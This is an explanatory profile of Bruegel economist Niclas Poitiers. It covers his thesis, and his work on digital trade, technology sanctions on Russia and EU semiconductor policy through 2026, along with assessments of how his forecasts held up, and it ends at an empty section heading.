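# Niclas Poitiers and his work on trade, technology and economic security at Bruegel

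## Training, doctorate and career at Bruegel

Niclas Frederic Poitiers is a German economist at Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, where he works on international trade, global value chains and industrial policy. He joined as a research fellow in September 2019, two months after defending a doctoral thesis in Barcelona on quite different subjects. Since then he has written about digital trade, sanctions on Russia, semiconductors, critical raw materials and economic security, which means protecting an economy against supply disruption, technology loss and economic pressure from other states. He wrote most of this work with co-authors, so few of the positions in it are his alone.

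### Bruegel and its readers

Bruegel was founded in 2005 and specialises in international economics. According to the World Economic Forum's *Bruegel* page, its members are EU governments and large international companies, but its daily work is independent of their interests.

The members pay for most of that work. According to Bruegel (2024), governments supplied 32.2 percent of the funding and companies 32.3 percent, while 28.5 percent came from outside the core budget. Every corporate member pays €50,000 a year, while a government's fee depends on the size of the country and its economy. No single member contributes more than 5 percent of the yearly budget, according to Bruegel's *Transparency* page, and the fees support the institute as a whole rather than chosen projects. Governments commit for a few years at a time, under agreements that also set targets. There were eight such agreements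 up to 2025, according to a Bruegel membership document.

Such rules limit what any single funder can demand, but members do have some say in the choice of subjects. The fellows draw up a research programme each year, partly from conversations with members, and the board has to approve it, as Bruegel (2025) explains. But Bruegel takes no institutional position, and the conclusions in each text are only its authors' views.

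Bruegel writes for policymakers in Brussels and in national capitals. It wants its recommendations to be feasible, but it is willing to make ones that cross political red lines. Some studies are for a named client. Pauline Weil, a research analyst who often wrote with Poitiers, worked on a semiconductor study for the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee and on another study for the German foreign ministry, according to her Bruegel staff page, *Pauline Weil*.

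### Value chains and the division of powers

In a global value chain, firms split the production of one good or service into stages carried out in several countries. The Dutch-based chipmaker Nexperia, for example, makes wafers in Hamburg and ships them to Dongguan in China for cutting and packaging, as Poitiers and Tillman Schenk describe in Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026). A factory in Germany therefore does not by itself give Europe a supply of finished chips. Since 2021, much of Poitiers's writing has concerned what governments should do about such arrangements. In the EU, the answer depends heavily on which government has the power to act.

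The EU sets trade policy for all its member states. The European Commission negotiates trade agreements on their behalf, and no member can set its own tariff on goods from China or the United States. Governments normally need the Commission's approval to give public support to firms, known as state aid, but they decide which factories to support and find the money. Bruegel notes that, in the case of chip plants, the Commission has very little authority to coordinate national governments.

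Export controls are limits that governments place on selling sensitive goods or technology abroad. An EU regulation harmonises the rules for chips and chipmaking equipment, but national authorities apply them, so the US government lobbies the Dutch government when it wants to stop the sale of Dutch chipmaking machines to China. National governments also decide whether to block a foreign investor. The EU's 2019 screening regulation set up a system for them to share information and consult each other, and it lets the Commission give an opinion on cases that affect several countries. The European Parliament has since endorsed a new screening regulation, according to the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry association.

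Calcara and Doppen (2026) warn that diverging national approaches to investment screening and export controls could fragment the single market and weaken the EU's leverage over larger powers. The practical objection to centralising these policies is that export controls need intelligence, which national services hold, and closeness to the companies under review, which Brussels often lacks. A recommendation that "the EU" should act can therefore require a Commission decision in one field and the agreement of 27 governments in another.

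### The doctorate

Poitiers took a bachelor's degree at Mannheim, a master's in economics at Bonn and a doctorate in economics at the Universitat de Barcelona, with a stay as a visiting scholar at Northwestern University in the United States. His first Bruegel staff profile, *Niclas Poitiers*, gives these details. He was also an adjunct lecturer in Barcelona.

On 11 July 2019 he defended his thesis, *Essays on Education, Fertility, and the Welfare State*, supervised by Xavier Raurich and Concepció Patxot. The university classes it under economic growth, education, labour and demography, and macroeconomics, but not trade. Its three studies examine how inequality, ageing and women's changing place in the labour market affect people's decisions over a lifetime.

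The first concerns American teenagers who drop out of high school. Countries with low and high social mobility differ mainly in how far children from poor families rise, and Poitiers attributes most of that difference to the likelihood of dropping out. In his model, children choose among three levels of education but cannot borrow freely against the income that schooling will bring them later (a credit constraint). Pupils who stay in school give up wages now (the opportunity cost) and can expect higher wages later (the return). In an empirical exercise on the United States, he found that the opportunity cost explains more of the dropout rate among men than the return does.

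A government could lower the immediate cost of staying at school, for instance with a grant to pupils, and pay for it by taxing graduates more heavily. The tax would make education less profitable, but dropout could still fall because the return matters less than the immediate cost. This inference from the model and the estimates would need a trial to confirm it.

In the second study Poitiers turned to the fall in German fertility, following women born between 1930 and 1965. He separated the number of children per mother from the share of women who have no children at all. If *n* is the average number of children among mothers and *c* the childless share, then completed fertility, the average number of children per woman over a lifetime, is

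*F* = (1 − *c*) × *n*.

In a hypothetical example, mothers have 2.5 children on average and 10 percent of women have none, so the average across all women is 2.25. If the average per mother drops to 2, the average across all women falls to 1.8. If childlessness then rises to 20 percent, it falls to 1.6. The German decline happened in the same order, with mothers first having fewer children and more women later having none.

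To explain the decline, he used an event study, a method that tracks outcomes around the date of an event, here the birth of a child. He argues from the results that women lose a great deal of working time when they have children, whatever their level of education. He then built an overlapping-generations model, in which young and old cohorts live at the same time and make their own choices. Parents in the model weigh the number of children against how much they invest in each, and some women remain childless. When the gap between men's and women's wages narrows, a woman gives up more pay for each hour away from work, and the model reproduces both stages of the decline. This shows that the mechanism is sufficient to produce the decline, but a calibration of this kind cannot rule out that other changes over the same 35 birth cohorts also contributed.

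The third study, with Gianko Michailidis, examines how ageing and income inequality affect public spending on schools and pensions. The model again has overlapping generations, this time with public and private schools, pensions funded by current workers, and voters whose preferences politicians weigh when they set the budget. In the model, higher inequality raises public spending per enrolled pupil and per retiree, but lowers public school enrolment and fertility. Spending per pupil can rise as enrolment shrinks because the money serves fewer children. A larger share of retirees lowers both kinds of spending, as well as public enrolment and fertility. Michailidis and Poitiers compared these predictions with data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found support for those on education spending.

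### From the welfare state to trade

Bruegel hired him to work on other subjects, and his first profile there lists e-commerce and European policy in global trade wars as his current work, with income inequality and the welfare state as further interests. A study of digital trade followed in 2020. He explained his understanding of value chains most fully in an April 2022 working paper with Marta Bisztray, an economist at the Centre for Economic and Regional Studies in Budapest.

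In *Knowledge flows and global value chains*, Bisztray and Poitiers (2022) start from an estimate that 23 global value chains account for 69 percent of global output and 96 percent of global trade. They ask how knowledge travels along these chains, and why a firm buys some parts from outsiders and makes others in a subsidiary. Part of the answer is the hold-up problem. After a supplier invests in equipment for a single customer, that customer can press for a lower price, because no contract covers every eventuality. The supplier foresees this and invests too little. Owning the supplier eases the problem but adds coordination costs. Sharing knowledge creates a further risk, because a customer must often share designs to get the right part, and those designs may then reach a competitor.

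The paper draws together studies from MICROPROD, an EU-funded research project, and has no dataset of its own. The studies use import and ownership records of Slovenian firms, a survey of suppliers in Hungary, Romania and Slovakia, Hungarian tax data on transactions between firms, and a panel of German manufacturers from 2000 to 2014. The Slovenian evidence fits the theory that firms bring production in-house more readily where intellectual property protection is weak. In the supplier survey, many important business relationships began with a new product or process, which suggests that firms must innovate to win such customers and may also learn from them.

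Hungarian car-industry suppliers that sell to multinationals are more productive than other firms in the same industry, but it is hard to say how much these suppliers learn from their customers because, as Bisztray and Poitiers acknowledge, multinationals may pick the better suppliers. The German data are about competition from imports, which raised manufacturers' productivity only when it came from high-income countries and threatened a firm's core product. Competition from poorer countries did not raise productivity and was associated with lower output, employment and research spending. In their summary, Bisztray and Poitiers also link competition from rich countries to more investment in research, but the German study they describe found no significant effect of such competition on research spending.

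They favour policies that create a legal environment in which long business relationships can form, with enforceable contracts and protection of intellectual property. They say little about subsidies or rival powers. However, they include one result closer to his later subjects, that value chains transmit shocks as well as knowledge. In a study by Fontagné and Santoni that they discuss, a third of the impact of a change in global demand reached firms indirectly, through their regions and networks. Two years later, Poitiers and Sekut (2024) returned to knowledge flows in *Knowledge spillovers and geopolitical challenges in global supply chains*, whose title reflects the changed geopolitical setting.

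In May 2024 Bruegel still used the profile that described his work on e-commerce, trade wars and inequality, although he had been publishing on chips for almost three years. The newer profile, Bruegel's *Niclas Poitiers*, which was online in March 2026, lists economic security, critical raw materials policy, trade conflicts, chip policy and trade barriers within the European single market. Both profiles mention trade conflict, but the newer one omits inequality and the welfare state. His output in 2025 was broader than either list and included working papers on export finance, climate risks to supply chains and the damage that COVID-19 did to low-income exporters. Early that year he also wrote two pieces on transatlantic trade and clean technology for CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

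The newer profile adds a management role, running Bruegel's team of research assistants and research analysts. He probably still held both posts in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed. His analysis with Schenk appeared on 13 May 2026. Bruegel's *Our researchers*, a staff list from the same month, omits Poitiers, but it also omits the trade economist André Sapir, whose own page, Bruegel's *André Sapir*, listed him as a senior fellow at the time. The omission is therefore weak evidence that Poitiers had left.

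### Co-authors

His main collaborations follow the events that European trade policy had to deal with.

| Period | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Pauline Weil | Semiconductors; EU rules for large industrial subsidies |
| 2022 | Weil, Monika Grzegorczyk, J. Scott Marcus, Guntram Wolff | Sanctions and economic ties with Russia |
| 2022 | Simone Tagliapietra, Wolff, Georg Zachmann | Russian gas |
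| 2022 | Marta Bisztray | Knowledge flows in value chains |
| 2023 | Marie Le Mouel | Critical raw materials |
| 2023 | David Kleimann, Sapir, Tagliapietra, Nicolas Véron, Reinhilde Veugelers, Jeromin Zettelmeyer | Europe's response to the US Inflation Reduction Act |
| 2024 | Kamil Sekut | Knowledge flows and geopolitics |
| 2025–2026 | Ignacio García Bercero | Economic security; local-content rules |
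| 2026 | Tillman Schenk | Revision of the EU Chips Act |

Weil co-wrote six of the eight texts from January to June 2022 on Poitiers's first profile. She left Bruegel that September. European Sources Online, a library catalogue of writing on the EU, lists the two collaborations of 2023 under *Poitiers, Niclas Frederic*.

Several of these co-authors were junior staff. Weil and Sekut were research analysts when they wrote with him, and Schenk was a research assistant. Conor McCaffrey, another later co-author, also provided research assistance for García Bercero and Poitiers's 2025 brief on economic security, *From strategy to doctrine*. García Bercero is a senior fellow. In February 2026, he and Poitiers wrote a comment for Bruegel with Ben McWilliams and Tagliapietra opposing local-content requirements, which are rules that favour goods with a set share of domestic production. Tagliapietra,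 whose work with Poitiers goes back to 2022, was to become one of Bruegel's deputy directors in September 2026, according to INOMICS's *Econ Appointments*.

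## Digital trade, AI and technology sanctions

A year after joining Bruegel, Poitiers and Dennis Görlich of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy wrote *Geopolitical Aspects of Digital Trade* for the European Parliament's trade committee. They examine how the EU can trade more services over networks while treating the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Their analysis is the third part of *Data flows, artificial intelligence and international trade*, a volume by Petropoulos, Sapir and colleagues (2020). Other authors wrote the parts on economic effects and trade law.

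### Data and the rules on services

Economists call data non-rival because it isn't used up. A retailer can analyse the same sales records any number of times, and so can anyone else who holds a copy. Data is also excludable, because its holder can keep others from seeing it, and a company profits from data only as long as it controls access.

Data and digital services are easy to copy and move, which gives trade in them great potential but lets companies shift their operations to wherever taxes or rules are lightest. Governments have responded with laws that reach beyond their borders. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects Europeans' data abroad, while the US CLOUD Act obliges American companies to give American law enforcement data stored outside the United States. Complying with that obligation could break the GDPR.

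Poitiers and Görlich concentrate on digitally deliverable services, which can be supplied across a border over a network, such as consulting, software or insurance. A consultant can provide the same service by flying to a client or advising by video, but trade law treats these as different modes of supply. They give the example of a professional who wants to sell abroad. A data law may require her to store her customers' data in the country where they live. Even without such a law, the rules of her profession may require her to live there or hold a local licence. Both sets of rules have to allow the sale, so a treaty that lifts only the data restrictions would not help her.

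The indices they use suggest that professional rules are a real obstacle in Europe. On an OECD scale of barriers to digital services, where 0 is fully open and 1 fully closed, EU countries averaged 0.14 in 2019 and the United States 0.08. On a 2016 World Bank index of barriers to services sold directly across a border, which runs from 0 to 100, accounting scored 36 in the EU, 76 in China and 0 in the United States. National governments regulate many of these services, which hampers trade between EU countries as well.

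Services grew from 29 percent of the value of EU exports in 2005 to about 33 percent in 2019, counting the United Kingdom as a member throughout. The US shares were about the same. In 2019 services made up almost 40 percent of India's exports but 8 percent of China's. Many more services are exported as part of goods. In 2015, domestic services such as research and design accounted for roughly 27 percent of the value of EU manufacturing exports, and about half of them could be delivered digitally.

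These figures cover services that could be delivered over a network, whether or not they were. Poitiers and Görlich suspected that direct cross-border supply was gaining on other modes of supply, but they could not confirm this with the data. Tax schemes that route profits through Ireland distort the figures further.

They also warn that digital markets tend towards a single winner, because an extra copy costs almost nothing and a network gains value with each user. A country with a slight technological disadvantage would then lose the entire market. This is plausible for search engines and social networks, but much less so for insurance or consulting, which also count as digitally deliverable services. In their own data, trade in these services between the EU and the United States was almost balanced in 2018, although the output of the large platforms may be missing.

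### Three approaches to personal data

The United States wanted data to flow freely and had no general federal privacy law. China required companies to store data locally and gave its government access to all of it. The EU keeps privacy out of trade negotiations. The European Commission decides alone whether another country's protection is adequate, and if it is, personal data can move there as it does within the EU. Without an adequacy decision, companies must rely on contract clauses and a few other mechanisms.

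The EU and the United States had twice agreed on data-transfer arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2000 and the Privacy Shield in 2016, but the EU Court of Justice struck down both because Europeans lacked legal protection against US government surveillance. Poitiers and Görlich therefore thought even a small group of countries was unlikely to settle privacy, platform rules and data localisation by treaty.

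They advised the EU to accept the limits that its privacy law sets and to trade more with economies that have similar laws. Japan, South Korea and "recently India" could form a privacy-focused digital sphere with Europe. On an OECD measure of how much countries' digital rules differ, Japan was 0.07 from the EU in 2019 and South Korea 0.16, which supports including them. But India, at 0.30, was further from the EU than the United States was, at 0.25. The measure covers digital rules in general, and India had only just introduced its privacy legislation, so the case for including India depended on how its law would develop.

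Within the EU, they recommended completing the single market for services so that digital companies could grow before competing abroad. They also recommended completing the capital markets union, a project to join up national financial markets, so that start-ups could find more venture capital. Their third recommendation, which relates to AI, was to invest in research.

### The passage on AI

Section 5.3 is short and mostly surveys other people's findings and concerns. It defines AI loosely, as a wide range of algorithmic methods that had recently become effective thanks to more computing power and better machine learning. It lists risks to civil rights that include facial recognition for state surveillance, deep fakes in disinformation campaigns, and discrimination by poorly understood algorithms. It also reports the concern that AI could replace white-collar administrative jobs, much as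 automation replaced factory jobs, and describes AI as likely to become more important for competitiveness in manufacturing. The section adds that machine learning that needs a lot of data could strengthen the monopolistic tendencies of platforms, and that military uses make AI a strategic capability in the rivalry between the United States and China.

On Europe, Poitiers and Görlich write that the Commission wanted "human-centric AI", based on seven principles that include human oversight, transparency and accountability. The GDPR already gave people a right not to be subject to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU lagged in training AI specialists. It ranked second to the United States, and roughly level with China, in the most influential tenth of scientific publications on AI, but almost all of the top tenth of AI patents originated in the United States.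 They caution that the United States and Europe have different rules on patenting software, which distorts the patent comparison.

Section 5.3 makes no recommendation, but in section 6.1 they propose that European research funds give priority to technologies that matter for Europe's digital agenda but not for America's, with human-centric AI as the example. This does not quite fit their diagnosis that Europe does some world-class research but fails to turn it into patents and competitive companies. More research money would not by itself close that gap, and their proposals on the single market and venture capital address it more directly. The passage also treats computing power only as a cause of progress, not as something Europe might lack, and does not mention chips, which later became one of his main subjects.

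### Digital trade since 2020

Poitiers and Görlich expected no solution for transfers of personal data to the United States if Donald Trump won the 2020 election, but they expected a government under Joe Biden to be more accommodating. In July 2023, under Biden, the Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, according to Wery's *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025). Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that it had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026.

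The French politician Philippe Latombe has an appeal pending at the Court of Justice, challenging the independence of the American court that hears Europeans' complaints and the safeguards on bulk data collection. A second dispute concerns the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the promises companies make under the framework. The US Supreme Court has upheld the president's removal of a commissioner without cause. The privacy group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the agency may therefore no longer be independent. Duball reports that officials on both sides reply that its powers are unchanged. The framework is in force but depends on American guarantees, as Poitiers and Görlich said any such arrangement would.

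World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on digital trade have become looser. In 1998 WTO members introduced a moratorium on tariffs on electronic transmissions such as software and films. The 2020 analysis noted growing resistance from India and South Africa. One estimate was that developing countries lost $5.1 billion a year in tariff revenue, while others were far lower. The moratorium lapsed on 31 March 2026, according to the World Trade Institute (2026). Most members supported a draft five-year extension, but Brazil and Turkey opposed it, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. On 30 November 2026 the WTO's director-general said that no area of negotiation had yet returned to substantive talks (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026).

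Sixty-seven WTO members have gone ahead with their own agreement on electronic commerce, which prohibits such tariffs, but other members have blocked its addition to WTO rules. In October the United States objected to the director-general's role as the agreement's depositary, and the EU defended that role, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

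The EU has had more success with individual partners. It signed a digital trade agreement with South Korea in June 2026, and the Parliament's trade committee recommended consent by 32 votes to five on 1 December. The agreement eases cross-border data flows and permanently bans digital tariffs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges towards landmark digital trade pact with South Korea* (2026). The EU and Canada concluded negotiations on 30 October, and their text is meant to preserve Canada's ability to regulate privacy, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026). The EU also has a general trade agreement with India that both sides want in force in 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU-India Free Trade Agreement set for 2027 entry into force* (2026). The EU has therefore moved towards like-minded economies, as the 2020 analysis advised, but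 through separate treaties rather than one shared sphere.

### Cutting Russia off from technology

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Poitiers began writing about obstacles to trade that governments were creating deliberately, rather than ones they should remove. On 22 March, he, J. Scott Marcus and Pauline Weil discussed software and online services in Bruegel's *The decoupling of Russia* (2022). With Monika Grzegorczyk, they wrote two more posts under the same title, one on high-tech goods (28 March) and one on European vulnerabilities (12 April).

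Western sanctions did not explicitly cover software at first, and most of the companies that left Russia did so voluntarily. Marcus, Poitiers and Weil expected little immediate effect, because even if Microsoft stopped new sales, the copies already in Russian offices would keep working. In the terms of the 2020 analysis, a seller has much less power to exclude a customer who already has a copy. All three expected the damage to come later, as maintenance contracts ran out and users lost updates. A ban on security updates would also expose ordinary Russians to hackers. The Russian government was considering whether to encourage piracy.

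They wanted news and social media to stay available. Blocking Facebook would cost the Russian economy little but deprive Russians of a source of information that their government did not control. For the same reason, they doubted that Russia should be cut off from the internet entirely, and described a narrower proposal to block only the addresses of military and propaganda agencies.

Russia did, however, need a continuing supply of physical components. It imported about $19 billion of high-tech goods a year, 45 percent from the EU, 21 percent from the United States and 11 percent from China. It made no high-end chips. Under the American rules, a Taiwanese company that used US software to produce a chip needed a US licence to sell it to Russia. Financial sanctions also made payment difficult. The four authors argued that Russia could not replace these supplies itself, because no single economy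 can replicate what a global network of specialised firms produces. They thought China might offer some alternatives, but at a high price, and Chinese companies seemed reluctant. They concluded that the sanctions would "deprive Russia of a future as a modern economy". In April they added that key Russian industries would soon stop functioning.

Europe was also vulnerable to supply disruptions. Russia supplied 30 percent of the EU's imports of enriched uranium, reactors and reactor parts, and five EU countries operated 18 Russian-designed reactors, for which other fuel was hard to find. Russia also accounted for 28 percent of world trade in raw nickel and 25 percent in raw palladium. For neon, a gas used in chipmaking, the main risk was the war itself, since three companies in Ukraine supplied 70 percent of world exports. Poitiers and his co-authors urged the EU to diversify and to avoid new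 nuclear plants that would tie it to Russian technology. They expected higher prices more than lasting shortages, partly because Chinese and Indian purchases of Russian metals would free up supplies from elsewhere.

### The forecast and the evidence

The prediction about key industries was the first to fail. According to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2023), the sanctions reduced Russia's ability to make armoured vehicles, artillery and missiles, but production continued because of large stocks of components, gaps between countries' controls and weak enforcement. A later Bruegel analysis, reported in IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*, found that technology imports had returned to pre-war levels. China did the most to replace missing electronic components, despite the reluctance noted in the 2022 posts.

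Yet 40.3 percent of the battlefield goods Russia imported in 2023 still came, indirectly, from manufacturers based in the countries that imposed the controls. This may mean that Western parts are hard to replace, as Poitiers and his co-authors had argued. Or the parts may have been so easy to buy through intermediaries that Russia had little reason to look for substitutes, a possibility the Bruegel analysis raises. Either way, the forecast was wrong about evasion, because Russia could keep buying from the global network and did not need to rebuild it.

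The 2022 posts were more accurate about software. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2023) found that Russia relied on unlicensed software and on hardware bought through unofficial channels, which made its systems less secure. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, judged that Russian companies had developed their own software more successfully than their own hardware. Later US sanctions also covered some online services, and the project-management service Notion and the website builder Wix were among those that left Russia, according to The Bell's *New US sanctions hit mid-tier online providers*.

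The long-run claim is harder to judge because "a modern economy" was never defined, but model estimates give a rough guide. EconPol's *Cutting through the Value Chain* (2022) estimates that decoupling from the United States and its allies would lower Russian real income by 9.7 percent in the long run. *Trade decoupling from Russia* (Borin, Conteduca and colleagues, 2023) estimates a welfare loss of 4.8 percent if the West doubles its non-tariff barriers on all trade with Russia. Both figures cover trade in general, not just technology, and neither fully captures the loss from engineers emigrating. A later study summarised by Re: Russia, a website that analyses the country, concludes that the costs of missing high-tech parts will be spread over time but will not disappear. Losses on this scale would make Russia poorer and more dependent on China, an outcome much less severe than the predictions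 in the posts of 2022.

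## Semiconductor policy from 2021 to 2026

Russia made no high-end chips of its own, and the EU makes very few. Poitiers and Weil (2021) had examined the EU's shortfall eight months before the posts on Russia, in *A new direction for the European Union’s half-hearted semiconductor strategy*. They advised the EU to strengthen the parts of chipmaking where other countries already depend on Europe, and not to pay for factories that make the most advanced chips. Poitiers has defended versions of this advice ever since.

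### How companies make a chip

Designers decide what a chip will do and lay out its electronic components with specialised software. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine projects light through a mask to draw the pattern. Another plant, often in another country, cuts the wafer into chips, then packages and tests them. Intel both designs and makes chips, while Apple designs its own and hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

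The industry labels each generation of chips by its "node", in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology. The latest smartphones of 2021 used 5-nanometre chips. Cars and industrial machines rely mostly on mature chips, at 28 nanometres and above.

In 2019 European firms had 2 percent of the chip-design market, while American firms had 65 percent. Europe made about 10 percent of the world's chips, but none of the most advanced. It is much stronger in equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, and it relies on components from the German companies Trumpf and Zeiss. NXP, Infineon and STMicroelectronics are strong in sensors, power electronics and security chips, where progress depends more on materials than on smaller circuits.

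### The case against a subsidy race

In March 2021 the Commission set a target for Europe to make 20 percent of the world's high-end chips by 2030, and presented this as a doubling of Europe's share. Poitiers and Weil pointed out that the existing 10 percent was Europe's share of all chips, and that it was starting from zero in high-end chips.

They also doubted that Europe had enough customers for such chips. The world bought 1.5 billion smartphones in 2019 but only 75 million cars, and the car industry accounted for 8 percent of chip sales. Most phone and computer manufacturers were in Asia, and the EU took 9 percent of the world's chip imports. Competing would also be very expensive. TSMC planned to invest $100 billion over three years, whereas a special scheme for microelectronics had so far allowed EU governments to give €1.7 billion in aid.

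Poitiers and Weil thought Europe could secure its chip supply by buying from more places, and could "free ride" on the new plants that subsidies were attracting to the United States. But Washington might put American customers first, so Europe also needed leverage. They proposed to protect ASML, Trumpf and Zeiss from foreign takeovers and to fund research into chip design and software. American dominance of those fields had allowed Washington to stop even TSMC from selling to the Chinese company Huawei. Design also needs far less capital than fabrication, and a designer can specialise in a few uses, while a foundry needs enough orders to fill an expensive plant.

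Poitiers and Weil's demand figures cover chips that manufacturers buy as parts, but not the chips inside imported phones and servers. They saw no risk that Europe would run short of these imported goods. That judgment was reasonable in 2021, but their case against advanced fabs depends on it. Their advice on design also had a problem, because Europe would be starting with 2 percent of a market that they said tends to be winner-takes-all.

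### Objections to the first Chips Act

The Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022. Poitiers and Weil responded that June in Bruegel's *Is the EU Chips Act the right approach?* They welcomed its support for research, although the EU would supply only €3.3 billion of the planned €11 billion, mostly by redirecting existing funds.

Poitiers and Weil were more critical of the plan to let governments subsidise "first-of-a-kind" fabs, plants that use technology new to Europe even if companies elsewhere already have it. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make cutting-edge processors, which gave them great bargaining power over governments that wanted a plant. Carmakers, meanwhile, were short of older chips. Poitiers and Weil objected that the Commission had not said which market failure it wanted to correct, or how a modest share of advanced production would give Europe more influence.

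The act would also create emergency powers based on those used during the pandemic. The Commission could buy chips jointly for governments and companies, require subsidised fabs to serve European customers first, and consider export controls. Poitiers and Weil thought these powers were unsuited to chips. A foundry makes advanced chips to a customer's specifications, which can take 26 weeks, so it cannot redirect an order as a government might redirect a shipment of masks. They preferred that companies hold larger stocks. They also warned that Europe, as an importer, would suffer if others copied its export restrictions.

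Their warning about overcapacity has a mixed record. They cited a forecast that some memory chips would become 16 percent cheaper in 2022. AI has since transformed demand, and European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) gives a projection that the world chip market will grow by 90 percent in 2026, to $1.51 trillion. The warning has held up better for mature chips. China's share of the industry's capital spending rose from 6.8 percent in 2012 to 42.3 percent in 2024, and the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) identifies a risk of overcapacity in some of these products.

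### What the first act delivered

The Chips Act took effect in September 2023. In their May 2026 analysis for Bruegel, Poitiers and Schenk conclude that it raised too little money and coordinated it poorly. They put the target at €43 billion of public investment, of which the Commission controlled only €4.5 billion, or about 10 percent. Most of the rest had to come from national governments, and by December 2025 the Commission had approved €13.75 billion of state aid:

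€13.75 billion ÷ €43 billion ≈ 32 percent.

Adding all of the Commission's own €4.5 billion brings the total to €18.25 billion, or 42 percent. By January 2025 the US Department of Commerce had awarded $33.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans under the American equivalent. Companies have to repay loans, so the combined $39.2 billion overstates the subsidy, but the grants alone were far larger than the European aid. A single department also had broad discretion over the American money.

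Europe's shortfall depends on what the €43 billion covers. In 2022 Poitiers and Weil described it as combined public and private investment. The act has done better by that measure, since the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), which proposes a replacement, counts more than €52 billion of public and private commitments to production facilities. But Europe still makes less than 10 percent of the world's chips. The Commission expects European capacity to grow by 30 percent between 2023 and 2030, which is too little to double Europe's share of a growing industry.

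Poitiers and Schenk's main example of failure is Intel's planned advanced fab in Magdeburg, which was meant to be the act's flagship. Intel cancelled it in July 2025, and its chief executive cited insufficient customer commitments as a main reason. This fits the argument about weak European demand, but Intel was also struggling to establish itself as a foundry, so its own problems may have contributed as much to the cancellation as conditions in Europe.

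The foundry company ESMC is building a plant in Dresden with €5 billion of German aid. The plant will start with 28- and 22-nanometre chips, which are much closer to what European carmakers use. The act therefore also supported the kind of capacity that Poitiers and Weil had recommended for the car industry.

### From self-sufficiency to indispensability

Poitiers and Schenk argue that the problem has changed since 2022. AI developers have found that more computing power produces better models, so they keep buying advanced chips. Poitiers and Schenk do not expect this demand to be temporary. In October 2022 the United States introduced export controls to hold back Chinese AI. Those controls depend partly on Europe, because China cannot make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines.

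They still consider self-sufficiency out of reach. A leading-edge fab can cost $20–30 billion, according to the European Commission. It also needs a dense network of suppliers, which took decades to develop in Asia. Its engineers need practical knowledge that few people have and that Taiwan and South Korea have little reason to share. European customers might then refuse to pay more for the chips. The Centre for European Reform, another think tank, also considers large-scale production of cutting-edge chips in Europe financially implausible.

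Poitiers and Schenk use the dispute over Nexperia to show that China can have leverage even over chips from a European fab. In 2025 the Chinese-owned company began to move production know-how to China and placed unusually large orders with a struggling Chinese chipmaker. The Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets, and a court removed its Chinese-appointed chief executive. Beijing then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China. Carmakers feared disruption to their production, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

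Poitiers and Schenk's alternative is "sovereignty through indispensability", which means controlling inputs or skills that other countries cannot do without. They expect this to give Europe influence in three ways:

- Other powers need Europe's cooperation. American controls on lithography machines work only if the Netherlands takes part.
- Europe can threaten to retaliate if another country cuts off something it needs.
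- Countries that depend on European inputs have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied.

The idea turns the 2021 advice on leverage into a test for public spending. Poitiers and Schenk want the EU to map the industry in detail to identify which chokepoints it should defend or could create, and which dependencies it should reduce. In *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, Schenk (2026) would give lower priority to any project that serves none of these aims. Such choices require expertise, and even countries with large chip industries have few officials who work only on chips.

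Poitiers and Schenk are wary of tying subsidies or public contracts to the purchase of chips from Europe and trusted partners. Such rules could create demand for European fabs but are costly to administer, distort the market and may achieve little. Governments bought about 1 percent of the world's chips in 2022, so public orders alone could not use a large fab's full capacity.

### The case for making advanced chips in Europe

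Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, wants Europe to design and make both AI chips and mature chips. France, Poland, Austria and Lithuania have suggested that European plants could soon meet at least part of Europe's demand for advanced chips. In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that Europe must secure its digital independence, according to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies that keep its hospitals and energy grids running.

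The economic case starts with the growth in AI-related chips, which the European Commission expects to make up more than 70 percent of the world market by 2030, while most other segments grow by about 3 percent a year. Europe's strengths are largely in the slower segments, and its car, defence and industrial firms buy too few chips to support advanced fabs.

In 2024, American companies supplied 96 percent of the AI chips sold in the EU. The Commission describes a chicken-and-egg problem, in which Europe has too few designers of advanced chips to fill a fab and no foundry that could make their most advanced chips. Intel makes 3-nanometre chips in Ireland, but only for its own products. The Commission hopes that new European data centres will provide the missing customers.

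The 2021 argument about demand is weaker now that data centres have become large buyers of the chips that European manufacturers did not need. But data-centre operators would still have to choose a new European chip over the American ones they know, possibly at a higher price.

The Commission's evidence on past shortages supports its case less strongly. The Commission reports that shortages cost European carmakers more than €100 billion in 2021 and 2022, and that the Nexperia dispute cost an estimated €5 billion in lost output. The Nexperia chips were mature, as are most chips carmakers use, so a fab for AI processors would have prevented little of this damage. The losses are a better argument for making more mature chips and building packaging plants in Europe.

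### How long a chokepoint lasts

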